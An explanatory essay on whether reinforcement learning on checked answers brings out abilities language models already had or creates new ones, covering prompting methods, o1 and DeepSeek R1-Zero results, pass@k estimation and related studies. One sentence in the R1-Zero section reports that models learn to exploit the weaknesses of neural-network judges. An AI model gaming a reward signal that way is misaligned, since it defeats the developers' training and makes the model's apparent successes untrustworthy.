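# What the shift from prompting to reinforcement learning shows about latent research ability in language models

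## What changed when language models went from being prompted to being trained to reason?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Until 2024, people who wanted such a model to do difficult reasoning worked mainly on the prompt, the text they gave it to continue. From late 2024, developers trained the same kind of model on problems whose answers a computer can check, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Scores on hard mathematics and programming tests rose steeply. Researchers disagree about whether the training released an ability the model had already learned from text or created a new one. The answer matters for predicting how soon AI systems will do research on their own, because some forecasts infer future ability from how well a model predicts text. Those forecasts depend on an assumption about how much ability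 a good predictor already has.

### Prediction and the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text from the web, books and code, and adjust the network so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It generates text by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding the token to the text, and repeating.

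This procedure rewards probable text, whether or not it is true or clever, and what is probable depends on what came before. The most likely text after a question is the next question on an exam paper, an answer on a solutions sheet, and quite possibly a wrong answer on a forum for struggling students. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning in the sense of probability theory, where the prompt is a string of tokens taken as given and the output is a sample of what would follow in a document containing that string.

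A wrong answer from a base model doesn't show whether the model is unable to answer correctly or the prompt led it to produce a kind of document in which the right answer is unlikely to appear.

### What better prompts achieved, 2020 to 2022

Early work on prompting found that a surprisingly large share of models' failures came from the prompt. The figures below come from models that developers have long since replaced.

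Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them.

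Examples that showed only questions and answers did little for problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to the examples. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then wrote out its own steps, and its score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rose from about 18% to about 57%. Small models gained nothing from these examples. Written steps help partly because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and each step it writes becomes input for the next. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a chain of steps can therefore reach answers that a single pass through the network cannot.

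*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt could improve reasoning without including examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The model in that test was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result is not clean evidence about a base model.

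Wang, Wei, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompt the same but sampled many chains of thought for each problem and took the most common final answer. This added about 18 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K. Voting can help even when most chains are wrong. If 40% of a model's chains end in the right answer and the other 60% are spread over dozens of wrong ones, a single chain is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many chains is almost always right.

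Voting only works, though, if the right answer is the most common one, and on hard problems it usually is not. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model of that year, solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt each and 13.4% with a vote over 64. Prompting and scale had brought little progress on competition mathematics, even though they had more or less solved grade-school arithmetic. By then, according to the same page, the best models did so well on GSM8K that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

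None of these methods changed the model's parameters. PaLM in some sense already had the abilities it showed when given worked examples, so it was natural to ask how much more it might do with a better prompt.

### Prompting for an author who does not exist

If the prompt selects the kind of document, perhaps it can select a kind that nobody has written yet. One could ask for a paper by a scientist more able than any living one, or for a paper dated 2050, and hope that the continuation contains better research than anything in the training data. People interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, took the idea seriously because they wanted the research. The post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* proposes using a generative model to simulate a superhuman alignment researcher. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model for the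 2050 contents of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, so that people could use future insights early.

The best-known argument for the hope comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever disputed Patel's objection that a system that learns to imitate people should at most match them. He argued that to predict text very well, a network has to capture what produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote it. In his view, a network that has captured how people's characteristics shape their writing can then be used to predict what someone with different characteristics would write, including a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

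The first step of the argument, that predicting text well requires a model of the people who wrote it, is plausible, because a network that cannot tell an expert from a beginner will predict both badly. The second step, that the network can extrapolate beyond the ability shown in its training text, is less secure. Training tests the network's predictions only within the range of human ability that the text covers, so it does not directly test what the network does when a prompt asks for more. Sutskever made the claim for a network that is smart enough, and said that the extrapolation should work to a decent degree but not indefinitely.

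Hubinger and colleagues give the main reason for doubt, even though they regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models. They suspect that current models, given a prompt dated 2050, tend to produce what an article from today's internet would say if it claimed to come from 2050, rather than what an article written in 2050 would say. Every document with such a date in the training data has a present-day author, usually of fiction, so the continuation that best fits the data is another text of that kind. A prompt that names a superior scientist has a similar problem, because the many imaginary geniuses in the training data were all created by ordinary writers.

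Hubinger and colleagues tried a milder version of the idea on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When the prompt was only a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the model generated text saying that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model generated text that claimed a full solution and began to outline one. Adding the center's name changed the output a good deal. But as the researchers point out, they had obtained a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the best attempt the model could make. An earlier draft of their paper used a future date instead of the center's name, but they removed that example after further tests persuaded them that the date's effect was not clearly real.

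Those further tests were small and messy. A GPT-3.5 model often classed newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It also rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it again when the date was changed to 2100, and it accepted a report on midterm elections in years that have none. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believe the model treated text about the future as fiction. Because the experiments add little evidence, the doubt rests mostly on the argument about training data.

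Their doubt is about whether prompts can draw out an ability the network already has, whereas Patel's question about where the insight would come from is about whether the ability exists at all. A network might be capable of superhuman work on some task, they write, and still never show it in response to prompts about the present, because no present-day author could plausibly have done that work. They propose either training on text in the order in which people wrote it, so that the model always has to predict a real future, or labeling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date in a prompt affects what the model predicts. Both remedies change the training, so they can't help someone who has only a finished model and a prompt.

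### Training on checked answers

In the same interview, Patel remarked that the models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. Sutskever replied that they were quite good at it when they could think out loud, and that he expected dedicated training to improve it. Developers settled on a form of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning tests for AI systems, described OpenAI's o1 as the "let's think step by step" idea applied during both training and use.

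In each round of training, developers give the model a problem with a known answer but no human-written solution, and the model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A checker, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a computer program, marks each attempt. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simplest scheme, in which a correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The training then adjusts the network to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable, and the process repeats with the adjusted model.

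The grade covers the whole attempt. As Sutskever explained in his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the score for that solution becomes the training signal for every step. A useless detour in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the idea that solved the problem. The detours tend to average out over very many attempts, which is one reason the method uses so much computing power.

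The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most detailed early account, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model of most interest is R1-Zero, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model learns to imitate reasoning written by people, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek used a short template with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer, and gave no instructions on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such judges.

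At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the model gets a question wrong all 16 times, the comparison gives no information about which attempt came closer to the answer, so learning has to start from problems that the model sometimes solves.

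### What o1 and R1-Zero gained

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 and later published a revised account in *Nature*. Both companies reported results on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number, so answers are easy to check and lucky guesses are rare.

| Model | One attempt per problem | Majority vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) | OpenAI |
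| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 attempts) | OpenAI |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, before RLVR | 15.6% | – | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1-Zero, after RLVR | 77.9% | 86.7% | *DeepSeek-R1* |

R1-Zero's gain is more informative than o1's because it compares the same network before and after training. OpenAI used GPT-4o as a comparison but did not say that it had trained o1 from it, so the difference between 9.3% and 74.4% may include the effects of different pretraining or other data. It also gave few details of the training, beyond calling it large-scale reinforcement learning and reporting that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more time to think when answering. R1-Zero's figure of 77.9% comes from the later version of the paper; the first version, from January 2025, gave 71.0%, which many discussions still quote. DeepSeek's finished product, R1,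 went through further stages, including imitation of selected examples, and reached 79.8% according to Nature Asia. Those stages make R1 a better assistant, but they also make it harder to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The base model's starting score of 15.6% was measured with DeepSeek's own template, and a different prompt might have produced a higher score. A base model may also already have had some training aimed at reasoning, since developers often add selected mathematics and worked solutions late in pretraining, a practice known as mid-training.

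R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although longer answers earned no extra reward. The model increasingly checked its results or started again with a different approach. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls an "aha moment". Anthropomorphic descriptions like this should carry little weight. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down such language in response to the journal's reviewers, but it kept this phrase. The jump in both accuracy and length at step 8,200 is more telling. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that point, so some of the final score came from giving the model more room to write.

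Outside the AIME, o1 improved on GPT-4o most on problems that can be solved by a long derivation, and much less on questions that depend mainly on knowing a fact. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from the 11th percentile of human competitors to the 89th. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies heavily on knowledge, its score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%. o1 removed about 23% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU, compared with about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, so GPT-4o's smaller room for improvement on MMLU does not account for the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers to open-ended requests, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for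 some tasks in ordinary language.

### Two hypotheses

One reading of these results is that the ability was already present and nobody had elicited it. On this view, pretraining had taught the network mathematics and careful work habits, but the base model seldom produced text in which an author sets out a problem and then patiently tries, checks and retries, because such text is rare in the training data. RLVR made it common. The prompt "Let's think step by step" had done the same thing less thoroughly in 2022, and the people who hoped to prompt for a superior author were right that the ability existed, but prompting was the wrong tool for eliciting it.

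A programming result in the o1 announcement shows that a model can be capable of solutions it rarely produces. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the extra submissions included better solutions. This model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether a base model is also capable of solutions it rarely produces. Testing that requires measuring how often the base model succeeds in at least one of many attempts, a metric called pass@k.

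The other reading is that training added an ability the base model lacked. Early in a run, some attempts succeed by luck. Once training has made those successes reliable, the model can build on them to solve problems that it could not have solved at the start in any practical number of attempts. The next round then trains on these new successes. Practice on five million marked attempts could create a skill as well as reveal one. If this reading is right, the base model failed on hard problems because it could not solve them, and no prompt would have changed that.

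The headline scores fit both readings. RLVR could have raised the score from 15.6% to 77.9% either by making existing solutions frequent or by building new ones. The developers' descriptions do not settle the question either. *DeepSeek-R1* refers to the potential of reinforcement learning to "unlock" higher capabilities, and elsewhere to "novel reasoning capabilities" that emerge from it.

Training could also both bring out abilities the base model already has and add new ones. A base model might, for example, already be capable of every individual step of a proof, and even have the habit of checking its work, but need training to keep a derivation of ten thousand tokens on course. The balance between the two effects may differ between the start and end of a run, or between mathematics, which is common in the training data, and a field in which people rarely write down how they reached their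 conclusions.

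## What does it mean to say that an ability is latent?

The two readings of R1-Zero's gain differ on whether the base model already had the ability. An ability is latent if a model does not normally show it but a specified, limited intervention brings it out, so the meaning of "latent" depends on the intervention.

A base model that usually fails at some kind of problem could still be said to have the ability to solve it, in several senses. In the weakest sense, the ability is *possible* if a correct answer has a probability above zero. It is *findable* if a correct answer turns up within a number of samples that is practical to draw and check. It is *trainable* if a small change to the model, such as brief extra training, makes the model succeed reliably. It is *promptable* if the right prompt makes the model succeed reliably without any change to its parameters or a checker to sort good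 attempts from bad.

### Why a probability above zero means so little

For each token, a language model computes a raw score for every entry in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A token i with score z_i has probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds for every finite text that the generation rules permit. If the Riemann hypothesis has a proof short enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, to write, then GPT-2 gives that proof a positive probability. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that any such model would solve every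 problem given unlimited samples.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model produces. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it nevertheless has very few abilities, which seems right. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular 100-token text about once in 10^470 attempts.

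People often cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes two common ways of doing so. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. All other tokens get a probability of zero. With top-p at 95%, the model never produces a token with a probability of 3% if likelier tokens make up the other 97%, so no number of samples will yield a solution that needs this token. The extreme case, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) calls greedy decoding, keeps only the most likely token.

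With truncation, the claim that a model could produce a given solution can therefore be false. But the claim is then partly about the sampling settings, because changing one of them can restore a missing solution without changing the network.

### Counting attempts

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a threshold. A question counts as accessible to a model if the chance that one sampled response passes the checker is above some small number ε, under a stated sampling procedure that includes any truncation. The choice of ε is conventional, and in experiments it depends on how many samples the researchers can pay for.

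The usual measure is pass@k. If each of the k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) includes a programming problem that OpenAI's Codex model solved in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including at least one success.

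Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples and count the c successes. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but the result is too low on average. Take a problem with p = 1/2, for which pass@2 is 75%, and estimate it from two samples. A quarter of the time both fail and the estimate is 0. Half of the time one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it is 100%. The average is 62.5%. Chen and colleagues instead ask what share of all the possible sets of k samples, taken from the n, contain a success:

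pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. In the example, the formula gives 0, 100% and 100% for the same three cases, and their average, weighted by the probability of each case, is the correct 75%. With ten samples, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its problems.

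Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can never succeed. If a model fails all of 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Successes can mislead too if the checker looks only at the final answer. On the AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, on the MATH problems and also checked only the final answers. It solved 0.27% of them with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. On programming problems, where the whole program has to pass a set of tests, no model in the Pythia family solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code. Another reason is probably that a working program is much harder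 to guess than a number.

When guessing doesn't explain the correct answers, pass@k can show that an ability was findable. Wu and colleagues compared a small model before and after a long run of RLVR on hard graph-colouring puzzles, which require colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The trained model solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts per puzzle. (The starting model was not strictly a base model, since its developers had already trained it on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.) RLVR made the model more likely to produce solutions that could already be found by drawing 2,048 samples and checking them.

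### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a task takes 20 consecutive steps, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. If a model gets each step right half of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Someone would have to draw about 730,000 samples to have an even chance of at least one success. Wu and colleagues drew at most 16,384 samples for any question, and that many samples would include a success less than 2% of the time.

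Someone also has to pick the good attempt from the rest. One can measure this selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Narrowing about a million candidates to one takes 20 halvings, or 20 bits. In RLVR or repeated sampling, the checker supplies these bits. In general, selecting a solution with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits.

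Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, in information theory, the same number is also the length of the message needed to specify the solution to someone who has a copy of the model. Their "excess description length" applies this accounting to what a model absorbs in training. The 20 bits therefore measure how much of the solution the model lacks. UNIFORM lacks all of it, and would need about 1,560 bits to reach one particular text of 100 tokens. Both models can "possibly" produce a solution, but the one that gets half of its steps right is far closer.

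Now suppose that training raises the success rate of each step to 95%. The model then completes the whole task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The success rate for each step has nearly doubled, while the success rate for the whole task has risen about 376,000-fold. Selecting a successful attempt now takes only about 1.5 bits of information, and a person could do it by reading about three attempts.

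Whether this training added an ability or released one depends on what one means by latent.

| Meaning of "latent" | Did the model have a latent ability to do the task before training? |
|---|---|
| Possible | Yes, but so did UNIFORM |
| Findable | No with a thousand samples; yes with several million and a checker |
| Trainable | Yes if a little training is enough to raise each step to 95%; no if it takes a long and costly run |
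| Promptable | Only if some prompt raises each step to about 95%, and then only if 36% counts as reliable |

Drawing millions of samples is expensive but feasible. Brown and colleagues mention AlphaCode, a competitive programming system whose performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. Cheaper sampling can therefore make an ability findable without any change to the model.

How trainable the ability is depends heavily on the checker. If someone trained on the 20-step task with DeepSeek's groups of 16 attempts and a checker that marked only the end result, about one group in 65,000 would contain a success, so training on that task alone would barely start. The model completes a five-step task 3% of the time, so 40% of the groups would contain a success. Someone could therefore train on short tasks first and lengthen them as the model improves, although it is debatable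 whether the whole programme would still count as a small change. A checker that marked every step would help even more. The model would need two tries per step on average, or about 40 for the whole task, instead of about a million full attempts. The solution contains 20 bits of information either way, but a checker that marks every step provides them gradually, rather than only after the model has found the entire solution by chance.

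The example also leaves open whether a success rate of 50% reflects chance or knowledge. If every step is a choice between two options, random guessing would finish the task as often as the model does, so the success rate is no evidence of a latent ability. But if the model has to find each step among thousands of plausible ones, being right half of the time takes a lot of knowledge, and it makes sense to say that most of the ability was there before training. Pass@k is the same in both cases at every k, so it can't distinguish them.

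### Competence, performance and trying

Linguists have long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. The terms are Noam Chomsky's, from 1965. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give the example of a bilingual person who nearly always speaks one of their two languages. An observer who never gave this person a reason to switch would underestimate their competence. People who think RLVR releases existing abilities tend to see base models similarly.

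Park and colleagues found a clear case of latent ability in small image-generating models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, with an input that specified size and colour, and then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. For part of the training, the input for "small and blue" did not produce the right picture, but the researchers could already get it by adjusting the model's internal representations directly. So a network can have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. However, this was a toy setting with two sizes and two colours, and the researchers knew what to adjust. Nobody knows which adjustment inside a language model would correspond to "do all 20 steps correctly".

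The distinction between competence and performance is useful only when we have evidence of competence apart from the performance. We can test a person by removing distractions, providing paper and seeing whether the mistakes stop. The equivalent for a language model is a better prompt, another sampling method or more room to write. If one of these raised the success rate on each step from 50% to 95%, we could fairly call the earlier mistakes failures of performance. If only changing the parameters does this, saying that the model was competent all along means no more than saying that the ability was trainable.

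Harding and Sharadin try to make the idea precise. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, in which the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They do not assume that models have intentions. To test whether an output is directed at addition, for example, one can change the question. The output should change if "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?", but not if the question is merely reworded. A model told to always output 57 gets 23 + 34 right but fails this test.

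This account rules out UNIFORM. It also distinguishes how often a model attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed, and training can change either. A base model that responds to a question with another exam question has not attempted an answer. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while chain-of-thought prompting raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Some of R1-Zero's gain could come from attempting the task more often, and it is natural to call that part of the gain release. The 20-step model, however, attempts the task every time and nearly always fails. On their account, it lacks the ability before training unless a better prompt or sampling method would make it reliable. Even at 36%, it is unclear whether the model has the ability, because they give no number for "reliably" and think the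 right threshold varies with the ability.

They count a fine-tuned model, meaning one that has been trained further, as a different model, so its abilities do not automatically belong to the original. But if a model learns a task from fine-tuning that uses very little computing power compared with its original training, they accept this as indirect evidence that it probably had the ability already. The amount of computing power needed might also measure how hard the ability is to bring out. This is a reasonable way to understand "trainable", and it makes the difference between adding an ability and releasing one a matter of degree. It also requires measuring how much training was needed, since Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour before fine-tuning.

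### Research without an answer key

Research often has no checker, and without one, findable abilities lose most of their value. Brown and colleagues measured this effect on the MATH benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. When they went from 100 samples per problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to choose an answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly, so the methods still failed on more than half of the problems, although nearly all had a correct sample.

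Selection is even harder in research, because a draft can take hours to judge. If an expert needs one hour per draft, checking the 730,000 attempts in the 20-step example would take about 365 years of full-time work. At a success rate of 36%, the expert would find a good draft after about three hours on average. An untrained model that has the ability in the findable sense is therefore of no practical use to this expert, even if sampling is free. In fields where proof assistants can check formal proofs or tests can check programs, a one-in-a-million solution may be worth the search. But a proof assistant checks only whether a proof is correct, so somebody still has to choose a theorem worth proving.

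For most research, then, the important question is whether the ability is promptable or trainable, and both prompting and training are harder without a checker. People usually find good prompts by trying many and keeping the one that scores best, which requires an answer key. Choosing the best of a thousand prompts can add up to 10 bits of information from the key. A prompt for research would have to be chosen using solved problems and then work on unsolved ones. It is also hard to tell whether such a prompt has worked. Harding and Sharadin list novel scientific discovery among the abilities that may be impossible to measure with a benchmark fixed in advance, because most people lack the ability and understand it poorly.

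Training needs a signal as well, and without a checker the signal may have to come from the model's own judgment. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests such a method, which uses no outside labels, and includes a task designed to make it fail. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which of two poems was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model's judgments of poems have nothing to do with the sun. That preference was arbitrary, but people have written a good deal about what makes research worthwhile, so a model may well have learned something about it. If the model's judgments of research questions still differ from those of good researchers, this kind of training cannot correct them.

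## Does the base model already contain the solutions that reinforcement learning finds?

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, rather than adding abilities, a base model with enough attempts should solve the same problems as its trained version. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base and trained models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually did better with many. They concluded that the base model already contains the solutions and limits what current RLVR can achieve.

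Yue and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, had earlier reported a similar trend, but only in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks.

### The crossing curves

Most of the tests used base versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For the main comparison, they used trained versions that others had published. Most came from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had applied GRPO directly to the base models, using training problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarding only correct answers. Two more, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, do particularly well on the AIME.

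Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples. They sampled with a top-p of 95% and a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the raw token scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on small, hard ones such as the AIME.

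With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As k grew, the base models improved faster, and somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts they overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The strong AIME models were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at k = 1, but they also lost their lead as k grew. Starting models also overtook their trained versions in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although these starting models had already had instruction tuning or distillation.

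The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves, because an average could hide that the trained model solves some new problems while losing old ones. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

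Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection to see how the effect developed. The table shows a run with GRPO. "New problems" are 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
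| Step 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

At step 150 the single-attempt scores had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed. On MATH500, pass@256 was slightly higher than the base model's, as it was with all five other training algorithms that the researchers tried. The base model therefore does not always have an advantage at large k, and the advantage is sometimes small. It grew as training continued, but overfitting also increased. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training set, and between steps 150 and 450 the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Some of the late narrowing may come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

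### Are the trained model's solutions likely ones for the base model?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the base model can solve the same problems. They hold that the trained model's particular lines of reasoning are already among those the base model would produce. To test this they used perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a text. For an answer y of T tokens to a problem x,

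perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})).

The researchers picked two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the 7-billion-parameter base model and 16 from its trained version, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers, so they were at least as predictable to the base model as its typical output.

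This is weak evidence, both because it rests on two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide the one step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on an idea whose first token has a probability of one in a million. That token adds ln(1,000,000)/1,000, or about 0.014, to the average negative log-probability, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. But it makes the whole answer about a million times less likely than if the idea were obvious. Low perplexity shows that the trained model writes the kind of mathematical prose that the base model predicts well, but the decisive step could still be one that the base model almost never generates.

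Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and another trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's, which they attribute to new reasoning patterns learned from the stronger teacher. The comparison is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of solutions when training supplies one. But R1 was itself trained with RLVR, starting from a much larger base model, so the experiment can't show whether its useful patterns came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

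Reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games such as Go, but Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR stays within the base model's range because text allows far more possible moves. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough for learning to begin, but it also keeps attempts close to the base model's likely outputs, since those that stray far are usually nonsense. On their project website, Yue and colleagues roughly estimate that reinforcement learning might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is very unlikely to find one with a probability of one in 10 billion.

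The argument is sound for a single problem with a fixed probability. But training changes the probabilities, and practice on shorter tasks can make a long one feasible, as in the 20-step example.

### Lucky guesses

Random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems given 1,024 attempts at each. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 and its base model solved 23, so these totals alone are not evidence of reasoning. Subtracting 19 from each total would not correct for guessing, because neither model guesses at random.

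Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's chains of thought for the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of the hardest problems, and it produced a valid derivation for five of the six that they could judge clearly. The trained model produced a valid derivation for four of its six.

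These checks show that the base model's rare successes often come from real reasoning. They don't show that its range is wider than the trained model's, since the base model led by only one valid derivation in each comparison. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

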